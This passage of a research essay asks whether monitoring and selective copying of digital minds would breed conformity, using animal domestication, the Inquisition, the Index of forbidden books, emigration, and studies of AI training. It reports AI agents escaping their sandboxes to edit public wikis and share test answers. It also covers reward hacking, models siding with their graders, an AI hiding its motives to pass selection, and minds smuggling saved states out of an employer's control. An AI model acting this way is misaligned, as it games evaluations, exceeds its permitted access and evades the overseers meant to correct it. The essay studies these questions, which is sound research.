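*Selection for reduced fear in red junglefowl changes brain composition* (Katajamaa and Jensen, 2020) examined chicks from the tenth generation. Brains made up a smaller share of body weight in the tame line, but this was mainly because the chicks were heavier, and the difference disappeared once the analysis allowed for body size. *Selection for Reduced Fear of Humans Changes Brain and Cerebellum Size* (Gjøen, Cunha and Jensen, 2023) found that tame adults had a larger cerebellum, a region involved in movement and in learning about danger, but with less densely packed neurons. Lord and colleagues report no reduction in brain size in the foxes.

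### Learning and exploration

The study of tenth-generation brains also tested learning, which is more direct evidence about thinking than brain measurements are. In one test, chicks saw five sudden flashes of blue light and then ten more the next day. Chicks from both lines were startled at first, but on the second day the tame chicks reacted less than the fearful ones. The tame chicks seem to have been better at learning that the light was harmless.

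In the other test, chicks found mealworms in a compartment with either striped or dotted walls. The next day, with the mealworms gone, the researchers recorded which compartment each chick entered first and how long it stayed. The lines didn't differ. But the test could easily have missed a small difference in learning, because it involved only 31 chicks and each had just five 30-second visits to each compartment. Researchers usually recommend 25 to 30 minutes of training.

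Selection for tameness did not clearly reduce exploration in the junglefowl and may have increased it. The experiments compared only one tame line with one fearful line, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Evidence about the foxes is more anecdotal. Undark's *How to Tame a Fox and Build a Dog* reports that tame foxes stayed playful and curious well past the age at which wild pups mature. Neither project seems to have tested difficult problem-solving.

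How far this applies to digital minds depends on why a mind goes unflagged. Some may go unflagged because they are calm and have no grievance against their employer, and the animal experiments give little reason to expect such minds to be dull. Others may go unflagged because they are anxious and avoid any idea that might lead to trouble. These are more like the fearful junglefowl, and selecting for them might well reduce exploration. The breeders also never penalised exploration, but an overseer who flags stray questions would. An experiment closer to thought oversight would breed from the animals that investigate least, then test whether their descendants are worse at solving problems.

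### A few fathers

Breeding from a few animals also reduces variety in traits that nobody is selecting for. Geneticists measure this with the effective population size, which works like the number of effective lineages in the flag model. If M males and F females breed, and animals of the same sex have equal chances of leaving offspring, a standard formula gives the effective size as 4MF/(M + F). Belyaev's 130 founding foxes therefore had an effective size of about 92.

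Dairy farming can make the effective population far smaller than the actual one. Artificial insemination lets one popular Holstein bull father many thousands of calves, and most of the breed's male lines now go back to very few bulls. If 20 bulls father all the calves of a million cows, the formula gives an effective population of about 80, and adding another million cows would hardly change it.

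Copying digital minds could narrow a population even faster. A calf gets half its genes from its mother, so the cows preserve some of the variety that the bulls lack, but a copied mind gets everything from one saved state. If an employer makes a million minds from 20 saved states, the population starts with at most 20 distinct minds.

A breeder can limit this loss and still select strictly. Trut's team planned matings to avoid inbreeding and kept the chance that a fox had inherited two copies of a gene from the same ancestor between 2 and 7 percent. According to *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, this planning has allowed the team to keep selecting for behaviour. Employers of digital minds could likewise limit how many copies they make from one lineage, even if they wanted only docile workers.

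### Guided and blind selection

The breeding experiments are useful evidence only if copying digital minds resembles breeding. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, argues that AI development does resemble breeding, in response to Hendrycks, who expects competition to favour selfish AIs. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's three conditions for selection, but argue that a process can meet them and still differ greatly from evolution in the wild. They use a framework from Godfrey-Smith to compare evolving populations along several dimensions. The last column of the table below applies some of these dimensions to monitored minds.

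| Dimension | Typical evolution in the wild | Copied minds under thought oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional errors | Almost perfect, and includes what the mind has learned |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Small if minds learn, large if engineers redesign them |
| Source of inherited traits | Mainly parents | One saved state, plus anything engineers borrow from other minds |
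| Reason for success | Mostly the individual's own traits | Work and thoughts, but also the monitor's mistakes |
| Control of selection | Nobody | Employers and overseers |

Boudry and Friederich consider control the most important difference, and they treat a population as domesticated if people decide which members reproduce. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, whereas selection among wild animals tends to favour selfishness. Today's AI systems are domesticated in this sense because people decide which ones to develop and release. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people have also bred dogs to fight.

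By this definition, monitored minds would be domesticated too. That may ease worries about selfishness, but human control could also make conformist minds more common, because docility and obedience are among the traits that Boudry and Friederich expect human selectors to want.

Here the overseer wants only safety, and uniformity is a side effect. Boudry and Friederich recall that Darwin placed "unconscious selection" between deliberate breeding and natural selection. A breeder who selects unconsciously favours certain animals without planning to change the breed. Thought oversight would be similar, because it would select for safety deliberately but affect curiosity unintentionally. If Belyaev was right about the foxes, he selected for tameness deliberately and produced white patches unintentionally.

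Boudry and Friederich note that engineers poorly understand how AI systems work inside. They point out that breeders managed without knowing about genes, though some of their potatoes turned out poisonous. They argue that such ignorance would not make selection favour selfish AIs. But the potatoes show that a breeder can control reproduction completely and still get a trait nobody wanted.

They also consider whether an AI could pass selection by hiding its motives. They reply that an AI would already need to be somewhat selfish to want to do this, and that the process would count as Darwinian only if selfishness built up over many generations without designers noticing and stopping it. They see no compelling reason to expect that. But weeds came to resemble rice without any motive to hide, and minds could likewise pass selection without one if their dissent went unrecognised.

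One clear advantage of guided selection is that a breeder who notices a bad side effect can change the rules, but the breeder has to look for it. The Swedish researchers could compare tame birds with fearful ones only because they kept both lines and tested traits they weren't selecting for. An employer would similarly need to keep some minds unmonitored and test curiosity regularly.

Competition could make such care harder to sustain. Boudry and Friederich note that market competition can produce results that no single firm intended, but also that it has made flying safer, because passengers value safety and airlines investigate their accidents. A gradual loss of curiosity would be much harder to notice than a plane crash, and customers who couldn't see it would have little reason to pay more to the firms that prevented it.

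## Historical evidence from persecution, censorship and emigration

Churches and states have punished dissent for centuries, and some nineteenth-century scientists thought this had worked like selective breeding for orthodoxy. Nobody has tested the idea in a controlled experiment on people, and history is harder to interpret than a breeding experiment on foxes because a society can become more conformist without any change in who has children. Frightened people censor themselves, people imitate their neighbours, and nobody can learn from books that censors have destroyed.

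### Galton's argument

In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), the English scientist Francis Galton argued that the Church had bred independence of mind out of Europe. It drew gentle people into celibate religious lives, then executed, imprisoned or exiled the boldest and most intelligent thinkers. Both groups left fewer children, so "the servile, the indifferent, and, again, the stupid" became the parents of later generations.

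Spain was Galton's main example. According to *Hereditary Genius*, Spain burnt 32,000 people between 1471 and 1781, burnt another 17,000 in effigy and sentenced 291,000 to prison or other penalties. Galton presumed that most of those burnt in effigy had died in prison or escaped abroad. He concluded that losing these 340,000 people, about 1,000 a year, had drained the country of free-thinkers and damaged its "breed". Charles Darwin repeated the argument in *The Descent of Man* (1871).

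This is an early version of the claim that oversight selects for conformity, and it includes all three of Lewontin's conditions: people differ in boldness, the bold have fewer children, and children resemble their parents. The last condition is the weakest here, because Galton assumed that children inherit free thought biologically. Temperament may be partly heritable, but children learn most of their opinions, so a heretic's orphan could grow up orthodox among orthodox neighbours and a devout couple could raise a heretic.

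The assumption supported Galton's larger thesis about race and breeding. He later coined the word "eugenics" for the project of controlling which people have children. He described the Spaniards of his own day as superstitious and unintelligent and blamed their ancestry, but he measured neither trait, and his description was itself a prejudice.

Galton also overestimated the number of victims. Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth (2021), in *The Long Run Effects of Religious Persecution*, estimate that the Spanish Inquisition held about 136,000 trials in its entire history. The charges included witchcraft, blasphemy and secretly practising Judaism, so many of the accused were not free-thinkers in Galton's sense. Some people were sentenced only to a mild admonishment and could still have children.

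Even Galton's figures imply a fairly small change. Suppose that Spain had eight million people, one in ten of them a free-thinker, and that the Inquisition removed 1,000 free-thinkers a year before they had any children. Over a thirty-year generation it would remove 30,000 out of 800,000, a selection coefficient of just under 0.04, which is about the same as in the main example of the flag model. Three centuries contain only ten human generations, so with perfect inheritance the free-thinkers' share would fall from 10 percent to 7 percent. At the modern estimate of about 380 trials a year, it would fall to 8.8 percent, or to 9.6 percent if children also inherited only a third of the difference.

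Galton's argument would fit copied minds much better than it fits people, because copies inherit learned opinions as well as temperament. Many of the people tried in Spain already had children, whereas a mind that nobody copies leaves no successors. Ten rounds of copying might also take ten weeks instead of three hundred years. None of this supports his claims about race, since a lineage of copies descends from one mind, not from a people.

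Copying would not make all of his assumptions true. He assumed that the persecutors had picked out the best thinkers, but a monitor prone to false alarms may flag minds more or less at random.

Galton also noticed that persecution in one country could benefit another, and he thought England had gained a great deal from refugees who fled France. A flagged lineage could similarly survive if a different employer were willing to run it. The lineage, or someone acting for it, would have to get a saved state out of the first employer's control, and this escape would not help if one overseer had authority over all employers.

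### Fear in Spain

The Spanish Inquisition existed from 1478 to 1834 and tried people for departing from Catholic doctrine. Its cases began with secret denunciations, and most of the evidence came from the accused person's relatives, acquaintances and neighbours. Sentences ranged up to burning at the stake, and officials usually announced them at large public ceremonies. In the mid-sixteenth century, when the Inquisition was most active, more than a quarter of its trials were for "heretical propositions", a charge that covered both theological writing and blasphemous remarks.

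Drelichman and colleagues collected 67,521 trial records. Many others have been lost, so they estimated the missing trials from each tribunal's typical caseload and each year's typical level of activity, which gave a total of 135,967. This is about 380 trials a year nationwide, or about 16 for each present-day municipality over three and a half centuries.

Trials were therefore rare. At 380 trials a year, a country of eight million people would try only about one person in 700 over thirty years. In the main example of the flag model, about 3 percent of minds lose their chance to be copied in each generation, roughly twenty times that share. If the Inquisition changed how Spaniards thought, it probably did so mainly by frightening people it never put on trial. That was also its stated aim. Drelichman and colleagues quote the theologian Francisco Peña, who wrote in a guide for inquisitors that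 the main purpose of trial and execution was to achieve the public good and "put fear into others".

They measure the Inquisition's presence in each municipality as the fraction of years with surviving records in which at least one resident was on trial, which they call "inquisitorial intensity". A year with ten trials counts the same as a year with one, on the theory that a few visible examples were enough to spread fear.

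Parts of Spain where the Inquisition was more intense are poorer today, judging mainly by how much light they give off at night. Their residents are also less educated, slightly less trusting of other people and more likely to attend church. A municipality with a trial in half of all years would have a share of educated residents about 2.7 percentage points lower than one with no recorded trials, against an average of 47.5 percent. The researchers estimate that Spain's annual production would be 4.1 percent higher if the Inquisition had never existed.

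The Inquisition might instead have gone to places that were already poor or unusually devout. To check for early wealth, Drelichman and colleagues used records of local hospitals, most of which dated from the early 1500s. Inquisitorial intensity was five times higher in places with a hospital, so the inquisitors seem to have favoured richer towns. Controlling for hospitals reduced the association with income by a third. Places with high intensity had also produced fewer famous religious figures before 1480, which suggests that they were not unusually devout. The researchers still say they cannot establish causation in a strict sense.

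The study can't directly distinguish fear from selection, because it compares towns and doesn't follow families. Nobody knows whether today's residents descend from the people who kept quiet in 1600 or from people who moved in later. The education results are weak evidence against selection. If removing dissenters had caused the harm, the number of trials should predict today's outcomes at least as well as the number of years with a trial, but it predicted education less well. When the researchers counted trials, the association with education disappeared in the full analysis and returned when they left out the largest tenth of municipalities. For income, both measures gave similar results.

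Other causes are possible. The Inquisition funded itself through fines and confiscated property, so it may have made towns poorer directly. It also banned books and was suspicious of educated people, which gave parents a reason not to educate their children.

Fear may carry over to digital minds better than distrust. Spaniards had reason to distrust their neighbours because any of them might be an informer. An overseer who can read thoughts needs no informers, so copied minds might fear the overseer and still trust one another. Their fear could also last longer, because copies would inherit it, whereas Spanish parents had to teach caution to each generation.

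### Censored books in Italy

The Catholic Church issued its first long list of forbidden books, known as the Index, in 1559 and the last version in 1948. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, tried to measure how much this censorship harmed Italian scholarship. They collected the names of nearly 3,000 published scholars who belonged to Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. For each scholar, they counted publications in library catalogues, including later editions, and checked whether the Index condemned any of that scholar's work.

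| Years | Published scholars | Share censored | Median publications, all scholars | Median publications, censored scholars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400–1469 | 210 | 7% | 72 | 2,300 |
| 1470–1539 | 401 | 11% | 93 | 1,200 |
| 1540–1609 | 773 | 8% | 73 | 880 |
| 1610–1679 | 778 | 7% | 40 | 240 |
| 1680–1749 | 782 | 5% | 27 | 170 |

Output fell sharply in Italy after 1540, but median output across Europe was about the same in the last period (51) as in the second (53). Censored scholars always published more than the rest, though the median censored scholar went from having about twelve times as many publications as the median scholar between 1540 and 1609 to about six times as many by the last period.

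Blasutto and de la Croix think talented people increasingly chose safe subjects. One example is Michelangelo Ricci, a capable Roman mathematician who gave up mathematics and became an authority on Church law. They acknowledge that the pattern could also reflect a change in the Church's policy. The very large lead in the earliest periods may arise simply because the censors were looking back over more than a century of books. They had little reason to condemn a book that nobody read any more, so the early authors on the Index were probably famous.

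To estimate the effect of censorship, the researchers built a mathematical model with two types of book. Conformist books agree with the Church's teaching and non-conformist ones don't. Each author reads several books from the previous generation, takes the best idea of each type and tries to improve on it. The author then has one possible book of each type, and a printer publishes the more valuable one. Censors remove a fraction β of the non-conformist books before the next generation can read them.

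The researchers' equation for the share of non-conformist books becomes simple when written in terms of the ratio of non-conformist books to conformist ones, here called r:

next r = (1 − β) × r²

The ratio is squared because being common helps a type of book in two ways. The quality it has built up carries over to the next generation, and the next generation has more books of that type to learn from. Without censorship, whichever type starts with more than half of the books eventually takes over. The researchers estimate that the Church removed 18 percent of non-conformist books. At that rate, non-conformist books need to start with about 55 percent of the total to keep growing.

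According to the model, non-conformists had a share of about 52 percent in 1470–1539, which was enough to grow without censorship but not with it. Their share fell to about 48 percent in the next period, then 41 percent, then 29 percent in 1680–1749. Without censorship, it would have risen to 62 percent. If each period had only reduced the ratio of non-conformists to conformists by 18 percent, as a constant penalty does in the flag model, the share would have fallen to just 37 percent. The additional fall comes from authors having fewer non-conformist books to learn from.

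The researchers conclude that without censorship, average output per scholar would have been 43 percent higher in the last period. They measure output by the logarithm of a scholar's publications, so this increase, from 4.2 to 6.0, means about six times as many publications for a typical scholar. When they varied their assumptions, the estimate ranged from 27 to 59 percent. The fall in Italian incomes over the same period had a much smaller effect, of about 12 percent.

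Roughly half of the loss came from books that later authors couldn't read, and the rest came from talent moving into conformist work, which the model treats as less productive. The exact split is partly a matter of convention, because the two effects overlap and the researchers divided the overlap in proportion to the size of each effect.

Economists call this movement of talent "self-selection", but it isn't selection in the evolutionary sense, because the same author could have written either book and nobody had fewer children or students because of the choice. It is closer to self-censorship, although in the main version of the model printers move to conformist books because the non-conformist ones they are offered have become worse, not because they are afraid. The researchers included fear of persecution only in one of their additional checks.

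The study therefore separates the effect of lost books from that of redirected talent only if its model is right about how scholars learn and how printers choose. The model also fits British data fairly well after the researchers set censorship to zero and gave Britain a lower starting point, which is some reason to trust it. But it implies that an uncensored Italy would have been slightly ahead of Britain in 1680–1749, when Britain was becoming a leader in science, and this is a reason for doubt.

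Some of the condemned authors suffered very little. The poet John Barclay went on the Index in 1608, then moved to Rome at the Pope's invitation and lived there until he died. Bernardino Ciaffoni had been dead for seventeen years when the Church condemned his work. So a society can lose much of its dissenting thought even when the dissenters are unharmed.

Among digital minds, the loss of books and the loss of people could happen together. An employer who doesn't copy a flagged mind also loses whatever that mind had worked out but not written down. If the remaining minds learn from one another's work, they would have less unorthodox material to build on, and unorthodox thought could decline faster than the flag model predicts. But where most work is already unorthodox, the same feedback could keep it growing despite the flags.

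### Who left Scandinavia

Between 1850 and 1920, about a quarter of the population of Denmark, Norway and Sweden emigrated, mostly to the United States. A few belonged to persecuted religious minorities, but most left in search of work, land or a freer life. Fear of an overseer therefore explains little of any change in the people who stayed, so emigration is a better test of selection than the Inquisition or the Index. Emigrants are also lost to the home population, much like digital minds that nobody copies.

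Knudsen (2019), in *Those Who Stayed*, asked whether the emigrants were less conformist than the people they left behind. Nobody surveyed Scandinavians' values at the time, so she inferred them from first names. Earlier research suggests that parents who choose a common name tend to want their child to fit in, while parents who choose a rare one tend to want the child to stand out. Names are also useful because parents choose them long before a child can decide to emigrate.

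She matched 936,125 boys in early censuses with later records that showed whether they had emigrated, and about 5.4 percent had. Boys with common names were less likely to emigrate. After she adjusted for family size, the father's work and other circumstances, a name one standard deviation more common corresponded to an emigration rate about 1.6 percentage points lower. An oldest brother's name also predicted emigration, so the names seem to reflect something about the household. Boys who lived with a grandparent, or in the district where a parent was born, were also more likely to stay.

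Knudsen then calculated how much these departures would change the average among those who stayed. If a fraction m of a population leaves, and the emigrants score lower than the whole population by a proportion d, the average rises by:

m/(1 − m) × d

For example, if a quarter of the people leave and their names are 30 percent less common than the original average, the names of those who remain will be 10 percent more common than that average. This increase is the selection term of the Price equation when emigrants leave no successors. Knudsen's figures reach about 10 percent in some Swedish districts, but are lower in Norway and close to zero in Denmark.

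Selection weakened as emigration grew. In districts that had already sent many people abroad, newcomers to America could join friends and relatives, and people with common names became more willing to leave. An overseer who made a monitor much more sensitive might likewise weaken selection if the extra flags fell on plain and curious minds alike.

The change seems to have lasted. In districts with a larger calculated shift, babies were given more common names in 2015, and residents gave less individualist answers in surveys between 1981 and 2012. This held when Knudsen controlled for the total number of emigrants. The evidence for the years just after 1900 is weaker, and all the name comparisons cover only 50 districts. Individualism was rising throughout Scandinavia during this period, so the claim is that these districts became more collectivist than they would otherwise have been. Knudsen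 reached the same conclusion in a 2021 version of the paper, which used data on 1.5 million emigrants and 10 million people who stayed.

Inheritance within families is too weak to explain such a lasting effect. When parents' names were 10 percent more common, their first child's name was only 0.5 to 1 percent more common, so a shift of 10 percent would have shrunk to 1 percent or less in a single generation if children had learned only from their parents. Knudsen expects children to learn from other people around them as well. If she is right, the change caused by selection lasted because children in districts that had lost many nonconformists had fewer of them to imitate.

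Copied minds could preserve such a change without imitation, and they would lack the protection that human societies get from weak inheritance within families.

### More emigrants and more patents

In *Mass Migration and Technological Change*, Andersson, Karadja and Prawitz (2022) studied emigration and patents in nearly 2,400 Swedish municipalities. Their main estimate is that 10 percent more emigrants between 1867 and 1914 led to about 6 percent more patents in the same period. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the loss of independent-minded people had made these places less inventive.

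Comparing municipalities directly could be misleading, since places that lose many people may also differ in other ways that affect invention. The researchers therefore looked for a cause of emigration unrelated to inventors. Severe frosts ruined harvests between 1864 and 1867 and drove people to emigrate, especially from places near the ports of Gothenburg and Malmö, where the journey was cheaper. Those early emigrants later sent home letters and prepaid tickets, so their municipalities kept losing people for decades. The method works if frost combined with a nearby port affected patents only through emigration.

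Economists disagree about whether this method is sound. Karadja and Prawitz had used it in an earlier study of Swedish politics, and Pettersson-Lidbom objected that about 30 percent of Swedish emigrants were missing from their data. He also objected, in *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (2022), that they did not control for migration within Sweden. Karadja and Prawitz (2020), in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom's "Exit, Voice and Political Change"*, replied that two tests showed no bias from the missing emigrants and that their results held up under different regional controls.

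The dispute also matters for the patent study, though more for the cause of the result than for its direction. Without the frost method, the researchers still found that municipalities with 10 percent more emigrants had 2.6 to 3.8 percent more patents. They also tried to reduce undercounting of emigrants by using the higher of the church-record and shipping-list figures for each year.

Andersson and colleagues attribute the increase to the cost of labour. Most emigrants were low-skilled, and many had worked on farms. When they left, wages rose and employers wanted machines to replace workers. Patents increased most in agriculture, food and machinery, and farms in high-emigration areas used more horses, which pulled the new mowing and binding machines. Engineers produced about 30 percent of all patents, and few emigrants were engineers.

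This is compatible with Knudsen. A district could lose its less conformist families, become more collectivist and still register more patents, because the shortage of workers made invention more profitable for the inventors who stayed. The patent study shows that selective emigration need not reduce useful invention, but it does not measure dissent, and a patent for a better hay rack is weak evidence of whether its inventor would question the Church or an employer.

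Karadja and Prawitz's earlier study is closer to that question. They found that emigration increased membership of local labour organisations and later support for parties that favoured workers. One explanation is that a worker with relatives in America can credibly threaten to leave, and so is in a stronger position to make demands. The people who stayed may have been more attached to their communities but less obedient to their employers. Digital minds would have this bargaining power only if they could take their work and their saved states elsewhere.

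When Swedish farms lost labourers to America, the shortage forced employers to raise wages or look for new machines, such as mowers. A firm that stopped copying its curious digital minds would face no such shortage, because it could replace them with copies of less curious ones at no extra cost.

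## Experiments and field studies on current AI systems

In two important ways, present AI systems resemble the copied minds that Hanson and Shulman imagine. A company that runs a language model can already replace one copy with an identical one at almost no cost, and training keeps what scores well. Brennan and colleagues describe a loop that runs many instances of one model, carries those whose actions earn a reward into the next round and drops the rest.

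Current AI systems are an imperfect stand-in for copied digital minds. It is unsettled whether they have minds, and none of the studies below selects systems for copying based on a record of flagged thoughts. The studies address narrower questions, such as whether rewarding approved answers reduces variety, and whether AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) adopt what other agents do.

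Most training also changes one model instead of choosing among many. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) suggests describing language models by their "cognitive patterns", meaning computations inside a model that influence its actions. In the theory Betley draws on, selection strengthens or weakens the influence of these patterns. A habit of following stray questions could therefore weaken inside one model without any lineage disappearing, which is closer to self-censorship than to the insurance firm's choice between two minds.

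### Training on human approval

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Developers then train it on people's judgements, typically by asking raters to compare two answers and making the kind they prefer more likely. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) found that models trained on preferences handled unfamiliar requests better than models trained on example answers, but gave less varied answers.

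*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) reports a similar narrowing in fiction. In a sample of 4,374 stories, those by gpt-3.5-turbo were more generic and repetitive than those by earlier OpenAI models. They often reused particular names and literary devices, and asking the model to write as a given author seemed to make no difference. The study suggests that too much training on approval may be the cause, but the comparison can't establish this because the newer and older models may differ in other ways.

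Following a model through the stages of its training gives better evidence. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a study by Liu found that training on example answers preserved variety and training on preferences then reduced it. After the preference training, 40 to 79 percent of the questions in a truthfulness test drew answers that all meant the same thing. Many such questions have one true answer, so this isn't necessarily a fault. Losing variety matters more for tasks with many good answers, such as writing stories or proposing research ideas.

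One explanation is that raters like what is familiar. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the narrowing to this "typicality bias", a consistent preference for ordinary text over novel text. The effect can be large even if raters don't dislike anything. In a standard formula for training on preferences, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets how firmly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose raters find all the answers equally good, but add a bonus for familiarity equal to α times the logarithm of the old probability. The formula then becomes:

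new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β)

For example, a model might tell three equally good jokes about coffee 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time. If α equals β, those shares become 78, 20 and 2 percent. If α is three times β, the first joke's share rises to 94 percent and the third joke nearly disappears. Raters who mildly prefer the familiar can thus nearly eliminate a joke that no overseer has flagged.

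Zhang and colleagues, who identified typicality bias as a cause, also proposed a workaround called Verbalized Sampling. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee instead of one, along with the probability of each, then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Where this works, training has made the rarer jokes harder to elicit but hasn't erased them.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that when models were asked for an even spread of choices, they gave the same option in more than 94 percent of calls, even though they could describe the spread. For some requests, the model's internal scores favoured one option by odds of more than a million to one.

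If the insurance firm started 100 copies of such a model and told each to pick one of four kinds of claim at random and look for mistakes, more than 90 would probably pick the same kind. If one copy instead listed the four kinds and assigned 25 copies to each, the firm would cover them all.

### Similar answers from different models

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that answers to open-ended requests are similar both within one model and across models, so an employer who uses models from several companies may get less variety than hoped.

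In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined three central Artificial Hivemind results. In the best-known example, models were asked to "Write a metaphor involving time", and their answers had seemed to fall into just two groups. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled each answer by what it compared time to, and mapped and grouped the answers in other ways. None of these methods supported the two-group claim.

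Schaeffer and colleagues also objected to the original study's baseline, which compared answers to one request with answers to unrelated requests. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a cake recipe, so almost any set of answers would look uniform by that standard. They think this explains much of the reported similarity, although some remained after they allowed for it.

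The original study concluded that developers would need to change how they train models, but the re-examination found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real, so the evidence that models from different companies think alike is weaker than the evidence that preference training narrows the range of a single model's outputs.

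Models could still become more alike over several generations if developers train new ones on text that old ones generated. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reviews research on this "model collapse", which can include a shrinking range of outputs and the loss of material from underrepresented cultures and languages. Copying a saved state involves no sampling, but when developers sample text for training, chance alone can cause some of this loss. If one text in 1,000 expresses an unusual view, a random sample of 1,000 texts has a 37 percent chance of leaving that view out.

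### Rewards for correct answers

Developers also train models on mathematics and programming, where a program can check each answer and reward all correct ones equally. Such a check doesn't favour familiar answers, so it might seem to leave room for several ways of solving a problem.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) explains why one method tends to take over anyway. In each round, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and training strengthens the methods behind the successful ones. A method that starts out slightly more common gets more attempts and so more reward, which makes it more common still. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates the same process. As with drift in the flag model, a method can take over without being better than the others.

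The process is hard to reverse because training can't strengthen a method that the model doesn't try. If the model makes eight attempts at each problem, a method it uses 20 percent of the time has an 83 percent chance of appearing at least once, but a method it uses 1 percent of the time has only an 8 percent chance. As a remedy, *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* proposes storing past successes and continuing to train on them, which is rather like restarting minds from old saved states.

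*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning can improve an agent's results while making a rare choice even rarer. In one experiment, an agent could keep using a key, which usually worked, or switch to a hammer. On new problems, training closed 74 to 95 percent of the gap in reward between the starting models and the best possible policy. When the switch made up one in 23 decisions in the models' initial training text, 9 out of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned to use the hammer. When the switch was rarer, training removed between a quarter and a half of the small probability that the models had given to the hammer.

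So a useful habit can die out under a reward that would have favoured it, because it didn't succeed early enough. O'Connor's risky laboratories face the same danger when a flag can end their line before their first success. This outcome isn't inevitable, though, since some long training runs on unfamiliar problems have reached solutions that the starting model never found, however many attempts it made.

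Training can change a model's habits quickly. In the experiment by Soubki and colleagues, a model came to follow wrong suggestions in runs of only 100 updates, although nobody rewarded deference. It answered 1,600 questions eight times each. The flag model's main example takes about 100 rounds too, but the model in the experiment was very small and its task very simple.

Training may narrow each model without making different models alike. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small language model 60 times, asking it to rate its own answers from 0 to 9 and using those ratings as the reward. Every run started from the same model and used the same questions in the same order. Before this training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5 and denied having feelings. Afterward, one version talked like a Party loyalist, another professed love for the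 universe, and a third gave itself top marks for a "complete and well-structured draft".

Zhong calls this a toy project, and many of the trained versions answered yes to any question. But most gave fairly consistent answers, so each run had settled on its own character. An overseer who rated all 60 by one standard would probably have made them more alike.

### Strategies that work everywhere

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It is meant to let researchers test explanations they have mostly argued about in words. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, training on a wider range of tasks favours strategies that work across many of them, such as working out what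 will earn a reward.

A simple calculation suggests why. If a developer divides 1,000 training attempts evenly among 10 tasks, a trick that works on only one task can be practiced in at most 100 attempts. With 100 tasks, that falls to 10. A strategy that works on every task can be practiced in all 1,000 attempts in both cases.

*Physics of RL* analyzes a toy model of this competition. On each attempt, the AI either reasons about the reward or relies on task-specific skills, and practice improves whichever approach it uses. On a single task, reasoning about the reward can win because it works better from the start or because it improves fast enough to catch up. With more tasks, it also improves through practice on the other tasks, if that practice carries over. Even an AI that almost never reasons about the reward at first can end up doing so habitually if its training is varied enough.

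The toy model assumes that getting better at a task in one way doesn't help with the other, which *Physics of RL* calls unrealistic. A reader commented that reasoning about the reward may be useless without task-specific skill, in which case training might just develop that skill directly. The same reader noted that arithmetic is also useful across many tasks, so varied training could favour general abilities unrelated to pleasing a grader.

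*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means earning a reward in ways the designers didn't intend. A model might see a way to cheat on a programming test but do the work properly because it expects a grader to notice the cheating. It is then seeking reward without hacking it, so it behaves as intended, but for the wrong reason.

Under thought oversight, avoiding flags would help a mind in every job, while a talent for questioning refused claims would help mainly in insurance. If van der Weij and colleagues are right, giving minds more varied work could strengthen their habit of avoiding flags and weaken their talent for questioning refusals, so it wouldn't protect the differences among them. But a mind could keep working out what the overseer wanted without sharing the overseer's opinions.

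Evidence that training produces reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of training and taught each one what its grader liked and what another authority, such as its users, liked. Later versions sided more with the grader. In the blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat this with the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect. The replication was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that the effect depends on how developers train a model.

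### Copying on a public wiki

Habits can also spread among agents without further training. Between 24 May and 22 June 2026, OpenAI's agents made about 15,000 edits to a few small German wikis. The agents were taking timed tests that required figures from public statistics sites, and they had discovered that they could edit the wikis from inside their sandboxes, the closed environments where the tests ran. They used the pages to share questions and answers with other agents taking the same test. Nobody had asked them to cooperate, and no agent remembered anything after its test ended.

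De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied 1,201 usernames from this episode. The agents could call themselves anything, yet their names combined only 256 distinct pieces, such as Open, Agent, Helper and Scout. If a fifth of the last 30 names contained Scout, about a fifth of newcomers used it. The popular pieces changed from day to day. In a simple simulation, newcomers copied the pieces of their names from recent ones and invented a new piece 7 percent of the time. The simulation produced 252 distinct pieces, close to the actual 256.

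The agents chose which pages to write on in a similar way. A page that filled ten lines of the recent-edits list was about eight times as likely to attract a new writer as a page that filled one, even when both had drawn similar numbers of agents so far. The number of agents that had already used a page mattered much less, so the agents were responding more to what was visible at that moment than to a page's past popularity.

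To study wording, the researchers looked at 17 choices between two forms, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth question of a test. If ρ is the share of form A already on the page, the chance that an agent uses A is:

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) × ρ

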